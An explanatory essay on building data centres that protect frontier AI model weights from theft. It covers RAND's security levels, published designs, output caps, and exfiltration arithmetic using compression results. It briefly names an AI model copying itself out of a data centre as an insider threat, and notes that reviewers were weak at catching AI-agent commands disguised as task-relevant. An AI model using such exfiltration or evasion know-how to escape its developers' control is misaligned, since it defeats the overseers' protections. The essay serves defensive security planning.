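# Building and testing a secure data centre for frontier AI model weights

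## What model weights are, who might steal them, and what counts as proof

A secure data centre for frontier AI lets a company run its most capable models without any outsider or employee being able to steal a copy. "Frontier" means at or above the level of the best models of the time. The centre must protect the model's weights, a file of numbers that foreign intelligence services, criminals, competitors and some insiders have good reason to want. Engineers have published fairly detailed designs for such a building. It is less clear whether anyone has built one, seriously attacked it and found that it held, and the answer depends a good deal on what one accepts as proof.

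### A model is a file

A large language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three words make about four tokens. The program turns the incoming tokens into numbers and multiplies them by very large tables of other numbers, called weights, to produce a probability for each possible next token. The weights start as random values. In training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, repeatedly measuring the error in its predictions and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. When training ends, the weights contain what the model has learned. Running the finished model is called inference. The model takes in a user's text and generates new tokens one after another, without changing the weights.

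Nearly all the expense lies in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one AI chip working for one year). It reports training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Inference, which means running the trained model, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), by an estimate from the same period. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only for inference. He needs chips to run the model on and its architecture, which sets which tables multiply what and in which order. He may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the file.

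A thief also escapes the owner's controls. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how customers use them. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a conference talk on data centres and weights, that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training, and the developer can no longer control who uses the model or for what.

A developer can revoke someone's access to a model, but not their copy of its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential a program uses to call a model over the network. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for roughly two weeks. Anthropic received an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes of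 learning of it. Nobody had taken the weights. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

A building can protect an AI company's model weights better than it can protect the company's other secrets. Few people need to read the weights in full, and the file is so large that copying it takes time and shows up in network traffic. An engineer, by contrast, can memorise an architecture. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats the theft of research ideas as a separate problem.

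Outsiders mostly have to estimate how large a closed model's weights are. The size is the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one takes, usually between half a byte and two bytes, and developers of closed models seldom publish either figure. RAND's statement that GPT-4 was terabytes in size relied on a 2023 interview with George Hotz of the Tiny Corp, who was an outsider to OpenAI. Elon Musk has reportedly put xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion weights, which would take up 1.5 terabytes at half a byte per weight or 3 terabytes at one byte, but outsiders can only guess which format xAI uses. The best first-hand evidence comes from Anthropic, whose February 2026 risk report describes limits on outgoing bandwidth as an obstacle to the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights". The company gave no exact size and did not link the phrase to a particular model.

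The arithmetic here uses a hypothetical 2-terabyte model running at ten sites, each of which sends out 100 gigabytes of output per day. The numbers are round and chosen for convenience, though 2 terabytes is consistent with the public evidence.

### RAND's scale

The vocabulary for weight theft comes largely from RAND's 2024 report. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier AI companies. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind an operation. It also lists 38 attack vectors, which are ways to get the weights or get closer to them, in nine categories. Some are familiar to any security team, such as guessing passwords, exploiting unpatched software or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less protected machine. Others are espionage techniques, such as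 reading a computer's stray radio emissions, tampering with equipment before delivery, bribing an employee or planting a job candidate. The list extends to armed break-ins and military takeover.

RAND listed an attack vector if its researchers found evidence that it had been used in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that had never become public. The experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with it in a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary security. As RAND acknowledges, the published scores are a rough centre of opinion. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1, the minimum, for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals can ignore those eight.

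RAND defined a Security Level (SL) for each class of attacker. Each level is the protection needed against the attacker class of the same number, and it includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | What it should stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; crude attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Most professional, opportunistic attacks of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups when the target is a low priority |
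| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, in operations of a kind they can run more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top institutions | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give priority |

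RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attackers. For SL5, the highest level, it asks only for a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them, conceding that certainty is not possible.

The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures would already be enough against everyone, while others thought that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Both groups included people with relevant experience, and if either is right, much of the money for an SL5 facility would be wasted. Public evidence cannot settle the disagreement, because hardly anyone outside government has seen such an operation succeed or fail.

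### The attacker at the top

The fullest recent description of the OC5 attacker comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker with the equivalent of about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. They work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and they can draw on state infrastructure and on access the state has built up over decades.

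That last item matters more than the money. Security teams often estimate a system's strength by what it would cost to break in, for instance the market price of an unknown flaw in a web browser. RAND warns that this misleads when the attacker is a state, which has usually paid for its tools already and can reuse them at little extra cost. According to press reports that RAND cites, American spy agencies alone carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. Google, Microsoft, Iran's nuclear programme and several American intelligence agencies have all suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security.

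Attacks at any level of the scale can involve insiders. The term covers anyone with legitimate access, including contractors and suppliers, whether they are willing, coerced or impersonated. RAND places the disgruntled employee who acts alone at OC3. A state can recruit or blackmail the same employee, or get its own candidate hired, and then support that insider with 1,000 specialists. Thiergart and colleagues add a newer kind of insider, an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the data centre, although their draft contains no measures specific to it.

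RAND's security levels mostly assume a foreign state that works in secret. RAND judges that a company would find it significantly harder to protect its weights than the levels imply if its own government were prepared to use its domestic powers to get them.

### Where the companies stand

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page about a group it hosts, the Institute for Security and Technology also puts current best practice at frontier companies below SL5.

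There is little public evidence of how far below that level the companies are. Most people would cite Thiergart's estimate, from a talk in May 2025, that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on parts of SL4 and some companies much lower. She leads the Task Force and talks to these companies' security staff, so her estimate deserves some weight. But it is one person's view, and she told the audience that nobody states these levels publicly.

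*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay that discusses events of that April, gives a later and slightly more favourable judgement. It puts frontier companies at broadly SL3, with some SL4 measures. Its main example is Anthropic, which lets only approved software run on employees' devices, as SL4 requires. Anthropic also limits outgoing bandwidth, but it does so through its network controls, and SL4 requires a limit enforced by hardware. This too is one commentator's reading of public documents. In its 2026 report on research ideas, RAND says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures of the lower levels.

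Anthropic's account of its own security is more useful, mainly because it includes what the company cannot do. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its ASL-3 standard, the stricter of its two current tiers of model safeguards, has been in force since May 2025. The February 2026 risk report says the standard protects weights against most non-state attackers. It excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, around ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The report says that defending against such people "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In RAND's terms, this looks like most of SL3, with a gap in the protection SL3 requires against insiders.

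Outsiders have questioned even the narrower claim. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company's weights are no safer than the cloud providers that hold them, and that Anthropic had in effect promised to withstand corporate spies at those providers. It concludes that Anthropic probably could not, though this is an inference from outside the company. Anthropic's deputy head of information security left a note on the post. Even if the inference is wrong, the point about cloud providers applies to any developer that rents its machines. A more recent commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters.

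Companies' promises and recommendations on weight security are easier to find than evidence of what they have achieved. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security as a common element of twelve companies' policies. The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic now recommends SL4 for the industry.

### Designed, built, tested, tested in use

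A security level is a claim that a given group of attackers would fail if they tried to steal the weights. RAND lists measures for each level, but these are its best estimate of what the level requires, and it says the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A company could implement every measure and still lose its weights through one stray copy. So when someone says that a facility "is SL5", they could mean any of four things.

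They may mean that someone has *designed* it. A document specifies the rooms, machines and rules, and reviewers have checked it for flaws. The public record for SL5 stops at this stage. The Task Force's draft is only version 0.1, concentrates on the parts that take years to prepare, and leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough.

A *built* facility supports a stronger claim, because inspectors can check the real walls and settings against the drawings. Faulty configuration is one of RAND's 38 attack vectors, so this check matters. Anthropic's ASL-3 controls are built in this sense, but to stop less capable attackers. When Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, it wrote that the first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect". Inspection is much better at finding departures from the design than mistakes in the design itself.

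A facility counts as *tested* once a red team, meaning testers with permission to behave as a real adversary would, has tried to get the weights out and failed. The target can be dummy weights, a worthless file of the same size and format. How much the failure proves depends on who the testers were and how long they had. Suppose ten people attack for a month. An adversary with 1,000 people and three years has 3,600 times as much labour, as well as better tools, so the ten testers' failure is weak evidence that the facility would stop that adversary.

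The strongest claim is that testers have attacked the facility repeatedly while it was in use. Repetition matters partly because even a weak facility can defeat a single attack. RAND notes that its scores describe a single operation and that many attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. A facility with a 90% chance of defeating each attempt has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten independent attempts.

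Ordinary work also weakens defences. Anthropic's February 2026 report describes how its staff review commands that an AI coding agent proposes to run. The review appeared weak against even simple attempts to disguise a command as relevant to the task. Reviewers probably stop looking closely because nearly all the commands they see are harmless, a problem that a test on opening day would have missed.

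Years without a detected theft are also no substitute for testing, because the facility may have missed one. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

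## Choosing what the facility will do and which design to follow

Before choosing a design, a developer has to decide what the facility is for. It may want to use its best model only for its own research, offer it to a few government users, or sell access to the public. This decision determines who can send the model messages, how long they will wait for an answer, how much data has to leave the building and how often the software changes.

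Researchers inside a company can work without internet access because they can walk to a secure room to use the model, but they need to run new code every day. Government analysts may accept delayed answers and software that never changes. Paying customers want answers within seconds from wherever they are, and some account holders will be attackers.

The hypothetical ten-site facility looks most like a service open to the public. At about four bytes of text per token, each site's daily 100 gigabytes is 25 billion tokens, or 50 million answers of 500 tokens each. Automated research might conceivably produce that much text, but it is more than the staff of a few government offices could read.

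Each of these jobs roughly matches a published design. The SL5 Task Force wrote its draft standard mainly for a company's internal research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building that runs trained models for national security users. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes a data centre that can serve anyone. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency, published it as draft SP 800-239.

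### What the existing standards leave out

A builder would normally start from one of the many established security standards. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a February 2026 report by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, surveys the most widely used, including ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. A control is a single required measure, such as having two people approve a sensitive command. The report covers only sites that train frontier models and have a single owner and user. Its main finding is that the standards work well for the ordinary data centres and office systems they were written for, but that their assumptions do not hold in a training cluster.

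The report identifies six gaps. One is that conventional security inspects data entering and leaving a network, but in a training cluster an enormous volume of data moves between the AI chips themselves, and the network that joins them has no points at which to inspect it. Another gap is the management network, which administrators use to control machines remotely through a small processor in each server called the baseboard management controller. Guo and Tomlinson point out that this controller works independently of the server's operating system and can install firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. An intruder who reaches the management network can spread through the whole cluster.

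The remaining gaps are a mixture of technical and commercial problems:

- AI hardware adds many components that the owner has to trust, and so few companies sell it that buyers have little power to demand changes.
- Training runs save regular checkpoints, copies of the half-trained model from which a failed run can resume. Each one is a portable copy of the weights, and existing standards do not protect them well enough.
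- Monitoring tools that work in an office may not keep up with the data rates of a cluster. Operators also have a reason to hesitate before isolating suspect machines, because every lost hour of computing is expensive.
- Outside classified settings, standards rarely ask for enough protection against stray radio and electrical emissions.

I think the gaps in checkpoints and the management network are the most serious for weight theft, because an attacker could use either to reach the weights without passing through the main access controls. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system and the management network as the most sensitive network on the site. It also wants a common vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft, with a response plan for each. Until these measures exist, companies must either run their clusters like traditional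 data centres or improvise their own controls, and outside assessors have no agreed basis for judging the result.

The report's proposed remedy is an overlay, which keeps an existing catalogue such as SP 800-53 and adds instructions for a particular setting, so that organisations already using the catalogue only have to learn the differences. Several groups have since published or presented broadly similar work. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), the European standards body ETSI issued a specification that covers, among other things, isolation between users who share AI chips and decryption tied to particular hardware. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from SP 800-53 and estimates that a company could put them in place within six to 12 months, though SL3 is not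 meant to stop a determined state.

The agenda of a July workshop at NIST (2026) shows how unsettled the field is. In one afternoon session, speakers presented an SL5 overlay, RAND's SL3 standard, a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and NIST's own analysis based on supercomputers. The next day, a speaker from the Task Force presented another overlay, for secure work areas. Guo and Tomlinson wrote the same month that AI data centres still lacked established standards. Anyone building a facility to resist state attackers therefore has to choose among drafts.

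### An isolated network for research

Thiergart and colleagues intended the Task Force's draft for an AI company approaching fully automated AI research. They expect such a company to get a growing share of its models' value from internal research rather than from selling access. If so, cutting the model off from customers would cost less than it would today. If that forecast is wrong, the design will be much harder to afford.

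The layout has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. It can span several buildings, including an ordinary city office, joined by encrypted links. Inside it are the weight enclaves, each within a single facility, which contain the only machines able to read the protected weights. Everything in both layers must be inside what the draft calls Red Zones, which are rooms built to an adapted version of the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where people handle classified information.

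The draft's rules are detailed enough to reconstruct the path of a request, though it gives no worked example. Suppose a researcher wants the model to design an experiment using a dataset from the internet. The dataset first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it for material designed to manipulate AI models, and people review what the tools flag. Once the data has passed, the researcher uses a terminal in a Red Zone, which has no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. If the weights are in another building, the request passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the request.

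The request then enters the weight enclave through a controlled interface. The enclave runs only tested and cryptographically signed software. The AI chips decrypt the request, run the model and encrypt the answer before the surrounding computer can access it. Because hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave, software there can discard the model's intermediate reasoning and send only the conclusions. The answer goes to the researcher in the outer network. Any code it contains for the experiment runs on a confined machine in that network, never in the enclave.

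Research depends on trying out unreviewed code, but the machines holding the weights should never run it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore allow such code in the outer layer and ban it in the inner one. This suits work that needs only the model's answers, but it suits interpretability research less well, because people who study a model's internal workings need the weights themselves. They would have to work in the enclave, where the draft prohibits interactive coding (writing a few lines, running them and looking at the result). I suspect they would find this one of the hardest rules to live with.

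Using several sites also makes it harder to move data. No network may connect two enclaves directly, and any transfer above the output cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. At the ten-site facility, staff would have to deliver each new version of the 2-terabyte model by hand, which is inconvenient but manageable. Training a model across sites is much harder, since the sites have to exchange updates throughout the run. The draft's only suggestion, which it describes as speculative, is for sites to exchange updates once a day on physical media. It also lists as an open question whether long-distance links can be made safe against a state. If they can, the rule against direct connections might be relaxed.

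The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, with additions in ten families of controls. It covers only measures with long lead times, so builders are expected to adopt most of the controls in existing high-security baselines as well, chiefly the American defence department's Impact Level 6. A detailed mapping between the draft and those baselines is still to come. A company could use the draft now to plan a building or negotiate with chip suppliers, but it is not a complete specification.

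### Starting from what must not be lost

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides from March, RAND researchers Comer and Young (2026) explain how they applied STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method from safety engineering. They began with the data centre's goals and the losses its owner could not accept. Security teams often begin instead with a list of threats, add a technical control against each and then assess the design.

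They then wrote down a generic architecture and the steps by which a data centre does its work, as one might for a factory. Next, they removed every step and feature the job did not need, which they call "aggressive pruning". For what remained, they defined how each controlling part had to behave and what constraints it had to obey. They repeated this cycle to refine the design and arrived at five decisions.

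| Topic | Decision |
|---|---|
| Availability | Service tolerates delay and may be intermittent |
| Software and connectivity | Fixed software, no networking |
| Equipment | Custom and special-purpose |
| Materials | Restricted physical inputs |
| People | Minimal presence on site |

The slides do not give a reason for each decision, but most of the reasons are easy to infer. If users can wait, the facility needs no live two-way connection, and its operators can shut it down whenever something looks wrong. Fixed software gives an attacker no updates to tamper with. Special-purpose machines have fewer functions for engineers to check. Restricting deliveries gives attackers fewer chances to bring in doctored equipment, and a small staff means fewer people to bribe.

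Each decision also has drawbacks. Fixed software keeps its flaws until somebody replaces it. Custom equipment costs more and has been used less, so there has been less chance to find its faults.

Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside", which directly challenges the overlay approach. There is a good argument for this view, since a control can fail or be set up wrongly, while nobody can exploit a feature that does not exist. But the slides offer no measurements. The evidence they give for the method is praise from an unnamed executive and a report that it got senior managers to agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months. Neither shows whether the resulting building would stop a spy.

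Like the five decisions, the design that RAND published in August calls for fixed software, minimal, purpose-built features, and limited connectivity and physical access. RAND calls the facility a secure inference data centre. It is intended to meet SL5 and does no training. Its machines sit in strictly separate partitions, and data diodes, which physically allow transfer in one direction only, control the flow of data between them. The protocols for communication across partitions are formally verified, which means they are mathematically proved to meet their specification. Such proofs become much harder as a system grows, which is another reason to remove features.

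RAND's public summary lists these parts but does not describe the route a request takes. Presumably a request enters through one diode, a partition holding the weights processes it, and the answer leaves through another diode. An ordinary internet connection could not work this way, because each end needs to reply to the other. This arrangement would suit a service whose users expect to wait.

RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that its constraints limit general use. Emergency response does not fit well with the March decision that service could be delayed and intermittent. The later design may relax that decision, or RAND may mean emergency planning that can tolerate an hour's delay.

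RAND says such centres "can be implemented today using proven technologies", though in 2024 it wrote that SL5 was not currently possible. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the new design leaves out most of what makes an AI service hard to protect, including most of its users. The new claim is also about the components. The complete system is still unproven, and RAND recommends that interested organisations begin detailed design and prototyping. Thiergart and colleagues, however, write that current commercial AI chips fall short of SL5, partly because manufacturers do not claim that the chips resist physical attack. RAND may compensate for weak chips with stronger isolation, or the two groups may disagree.

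Another limitation of any inference-only facility is that it protects only its own copy of the weights. The separate site that trained the model has probably kept a copy too, and a thief would target that site instead unless it is equally secure.

### Adapting the supercomputer

Government laboratories have run supercomputers for decades, and NIST had already published a security architecture and an overlay for them when Guo and Tomlinson began. AI data centres resemble these systems in many ways, so the two researchers started from the earlier work and asked what had changed.

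The design divides the data centre into four zones. The access zone connects to outside networks. The computing zone holds the AI chips, and the data storage zone holds datasets and models. Administrators control the system from the management zone, where security staff usually watch for attacks too.

A request in this design can come straight from the internet. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question about company documents. The request arrives at an AI gateway in the access zone. The zone checks the customer's identity, and the gateway can filter out malicious prompts, count tokens and enforce limits on use. The gateway then sends the request to a suitable server in the computing zone, where the chips keep the weights in fast memory. If the answer depends on the documents, the system retrieves them from storage or an outside database. The answer returns through the gateway, which can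 check it for sensitive information. The system logs the question and the answer so security staff can look for suspicious patterns.

This design works like a commercial AI service, and it is far more exposed than the others. Its access zone also contains data transfer nodes, which move large datasets in and out at high speed. These are useful to anyone running an AI business, but they could also help someone steal a 2-terabyte file. Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security data centres can limit the transfer rate at their gateways in both directions, but they make this optional and suggest no figure.

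They also list distillation attacks, which the isolated designs largely prevent. In these attacks, an outsider sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a smaller, cheaper model on the answers. This produces a partial imitation of the original model without access to its weights. Any service open to the public faces this risk, however secure its building is.

The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related project, although it does describe supply-chain and insider threats. A company could follow all of its advice and still have no defence against a bribed technician or a radio receiver across the street. Following the draft is therefore not enough to claim SL5, and it is presented as a foundation for later guidelines.

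Builders may still need to follow the NIST guidance. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, notes that the guidance is voluntary for private companies but that earlier NIST publications have ended up in government contracts. The public comment period closed on 25 September 2026, and a company hoping to sell AI services to federal agencies could find a later version in its contracts.

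The table puts the designs side by side.

| Design | Users served | Connectivity | Software changes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Network, from Thiergart and colleagues | A company's own researchers and AI models | Air gap around the whole network; capped output from the enclaves | Frequent in the outer network; only tested and signed code in the enclaves | Version 0.1, limited to measures with long lead times |
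| Secure inference data centre, from RAND | National security and emergency users; pilot projects | Very limited, through one-way diodes | Fixed software | RAND considers it buildable now; detailed design and prototypes still to come |
| Four-zone data centre, from Guo and Tomlinson | Potentially anyone, including many customers on shared machines | Open to outside networks through a gateway; rate limits optional | Frequent, with human approval before a model goes into service | Initial public draft; computing environment only |

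### Isolation or public service

Both designs intended to reach SL5 keep the public off the network. Thiergart and colleagues mark the SP 800-53 entry on publicly accessible parts of a network "Not applicable", and RAND's limits on connectivity have much the same effect. The design that does allow public access is not claimed to stop a top-priority state operation.

The strongest evidence that a frontier model can be both widely used and safe from theft would be a record of failed attacks on a facility in use. An isolated facility can collect such a record, but because its network has no public entrance, the record would provide little evidence of how well a gateway resists attacks when millions of strangers can send it whatever they like. If the users were intelligence agencies, much of the record would probably be secret as well.

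One response is to build two facilities, keeping the most capable model in an isolated one and selling an older or weaker model from an ordinary data centre. This works as long as the models differ and the public one is not worth a state's best efforts to steal. If the company sells the same model that it uses for research, the isolated facility adds very little protection, because a thief can take the copy in the ordinary data centre. Companies have a commercial incentive to sell the same model, since customers will pay most for the best one.

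The alternative is a hybrid that keeps the weight enclave but gives up the air gap. A public gateway of the kind Guo and Tomlinson describe would sit outside the enclave and pass requests in, and answers would come out through the hardware cap. Neither draft specifies this design, and the Task Force's rules forbid it because it would give an attacker on the internet a path, however narrow, to the machines that hold the weights.

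I think the hybrid is nonetheless the most promising basis for a public service. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap on outgoing data to limit the loss even if every other defence fails, and a physical cap works the same way whether the network beyond it is closed or open. A builder could also apply Comer and Young's advice to the enclave by reducing it to the few functions that inference needs, and keep the complicated general-purpose software in the gateway, which holds no weights.

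There are two serious objections to the cap. It is useful only if the weights are much larger than the output the facility needs to send, as its proposers acknowledge, and every additional customer adds to that output. It also cannot prevent distillation, because the attacker is collecting answers that the facility is meant to provide. The gateway would have to detect distillation by watching for suspicious patterns of use, which is a much less certain defence than a physical limit.

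The hypothetical facility follows the hybrid design. Each site has one enclave, which holds a full copy of the model, and a public gateway outside the enclave, which receives the day's output.

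## Calculating how much data may leave

The hypothetical facility depends heavily on the cap on what each enclave can send out. If the cap is too high, a thief who has taken over the machines can copy the weights out before anyone reacts. If it is too low, customers will not get their answers. Checking whether a safe value exists in between takes only simple arithmetic, but some of the inputs are hard to determine.

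### Large files and short answers

Ryan Greenblatt argued for a cap on outgoing data in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 blog post for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Most secrets worth stealing, such as a dissident's emails or a company's source code, are small enough to slip out among ordinary traffic, so the owner has to keep thieves off the machines altogether. Model weights fill terabytes, while a model's answers are mostly text and take up very little space, so an operator may be able to set a limit that leaves room for the answers but not for the weights. The limit still works after an attacker has taken over every server behind it, as long as the attacker cannot alter the equipment that enforces it.

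In the strongest version of the idea, a model sends out less data in its whole working life than its weights take up. A thief then couldn't steal all the weights even if he used every outgoing byte and nobody noticed. Greenblatt thought this might be possible for a company's best model. He started from the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule of thumb that developers get the most capable model for their computing budget by training it on about 20 tokens per weight. He argued that customers would probably put at most 10 or 100 times as many tokens through the model as were used to train it, and perhaps far fewer, because a company with more demand than that would do better to spend the money on training a better model. He therefore suggested that the number of tokens a model generates might be close to its number of weights.

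That conclusion is on the optimistic side of Greenblatt's range. If the model handles only as many tokens in use as in training, it handles 20 for every weight, and at the top of the range it handles 2,000. At four bytes per token and one byte per weight, 2,000 tokens per weight would mean 8,000 bytes of text for every byte of weights. But much of that text never has to leave. Most tokens are probably in users' prompts, which only travel inwards, and the model's intermediate reasoning and rejected drafts can also stay inside. Greenblatt called this ratio the main uncertainty in his proposal.

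His worked example also depends on compressing the text. He imagined a future GPT-6 that takes up 100 terabytes and writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people. At four bytes per token, the books would take up 3,200 terabytes, or 32 times the size of the model. They shrink to about 10 terabytes only with very optimistic compression. The example also assumes a huge model, whereas public evidence suggests that today's models take up a few terabytes, and a smaller model is easier to steal.

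Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that a cap could cheaply force thieves to breach the building's physical security, for instance by carrying the weights out on a thumb drive. He gave about 60% to the weaker claim that restricting and compressing the output would be a useful line of defence without strong guarantees. His estimates are informed guesses, since he had spent 30 to 50 hours thinking about the subject, said he was not a security expert and had not had specialists review the post.

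Greenblatt also listed attacks that a cap on outgoing data does not stop. An intruder can leave the weights in place and use the stolen access to run the model for his own purposes. He could also train a smaller imitation inside the data centre and steal that instead. Training it would occupy many chips for a long time, so it would be hard to hide, and Greenblatt doubted that it would be much easier than training a model elsewhere.

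### How long a theft takes

If a model's lifetime output is larger than its weights, a cap cannot rule out theft, but it can make theft slow. The time a thief needs is

T = S / (c × f × B)

where

- T is the time in days
- S is the size of the weights
- c is the factor by which the thief can shrink them before sending them
- f is the share of the outgoing data that the thief controls
- B is the cap, in data per day.

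Suppose a thief has taken over one site of the hypothetical facility and controls everything that leaves it, so f is 1. At 100 gigabytes a day, he needs 20 days to send the 2-terabyte file. If he can first shrink it tenfold, to 200 gigabytes, he needs 2 days.

The facility has ten sites that each hold the same file, so a thief with access to all of them can take a different tenth of the weights from each. At their combined output of 1 terabyte a day, this takes 2 days for the full file and 4.8 hours for the shrunken one. If the sites all run the same software, a single unknown flaw could open all ten, so the cautious choice is to use the whole company's output for B. Each site would have to be limited to 10 gigabytes a day to get back to 20 days for the full file. Opening an eleventh site with the same daily cap per site would make theft faster, even if every enclave stayed as secure as before.

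The share f depends on how much attention the thief is willing to attract. If he takes all the outgoing capacity, every customer's request fails and the operator notices within minutes. To stay hidden, he has to let most of the real answers through. Redwood Research argues in its post that he would find it hard to generate a huge amount of fake traffic for long, and that users would notice if he tampered with too many real answers. He might therefore control only a small fraction of the output.

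A thief can use any spare capacity under the cap to send out weights. Demand varies during the day, so an operator has to set the cap above the average output or turn customers away at busy times. If customers use 60 gigabytes on a typical day and the cap is 100, a thief can send 40 gigabytes without delaying any answers. The hypothetical facility has no spare capacity because its cap equals its output, but a real one would need some.

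### How far the weights will shrink

The factor c matters as much as the cap itself, but there was little public evidence on it before *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) measured it. Companies already compress their models by up to about four times, with little loss of quality, to make them cheaper to run. A thief can compress a model further because he does not have to run it in its compressed form. He can repair it after the theft with some extra training, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

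The team tested two openly available models from the Qwen2 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They shrank each model to three sizes, gave each shrunken version the repair training and measured its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Guessing earns about 25% on this exam. The shrink factors in the table assume that the original model stores each weight in 16 bits.

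| Model | Bits per weight | Shrink factor | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.52 | 11 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when it shrank about 14-fold, which the paper rounds up to 16-fold. When an existing compression tool shrank the same model to that size, the model scored no better than guessing. Random weights given the same repair training also scored no better than guessing, so the ability must have come from the stolen file and not from the repair.

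The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at a factor of about 11. A thief would be left with a model no better on this exam than a much smaller one he could download for free. But the comparison isn't fair, because the team gave the small model 1 billion tokens of repair training and the large one only 50 million, which is less than a state would use.

Brown and colleagues claim shrink factors of 16 to 100 "with minimal trade-offs", but the evidence for the upper part of that range is indirect. They found that the weights of a larger model, Llama-3-70B, stayed close to the originals even at a factor of 160, but they did not run full evaluations to check whether the shrunken model was still useful. They also saw signs that bigger models are easier to shrink. If that holds for frontier models, which are many times bigger still, a factor of ten is too low for planning.

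However, these factors start from 16 bits per weight, and many companies run their models at eight or four. A thief who can get down to 1.15 bits per weight would shrink a 16-bit file about 14-fold but a four-bit file only about 3.5-fold. At a single site of the hypothetical facility, with f at 1, the theft would take 1.4 days for the 16-bit file and almost six for the four-bit file. An operator therefore has to work out c from the format it stores the model in. Ten is a reasonable round value of c for the example, but the evidence would fit anything from about three to well over a hundred.

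The same team tried three ways of protecting the weights themselves. The most direct was retraining a model to make its weights harder to compress. In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the compressed file was 3 to 10% larger than before. That adds one and a half to five hours for the thief who needs 2 days.

In 2023, Buck Shlegeris proposed another defence, which is to regularly rearrange the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days should not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could undo much of the rearrangement. They recovered a usable version of one layer with few resources, although recovering the whole model at once looked much harder. They concluded that the method is not enough on its own.

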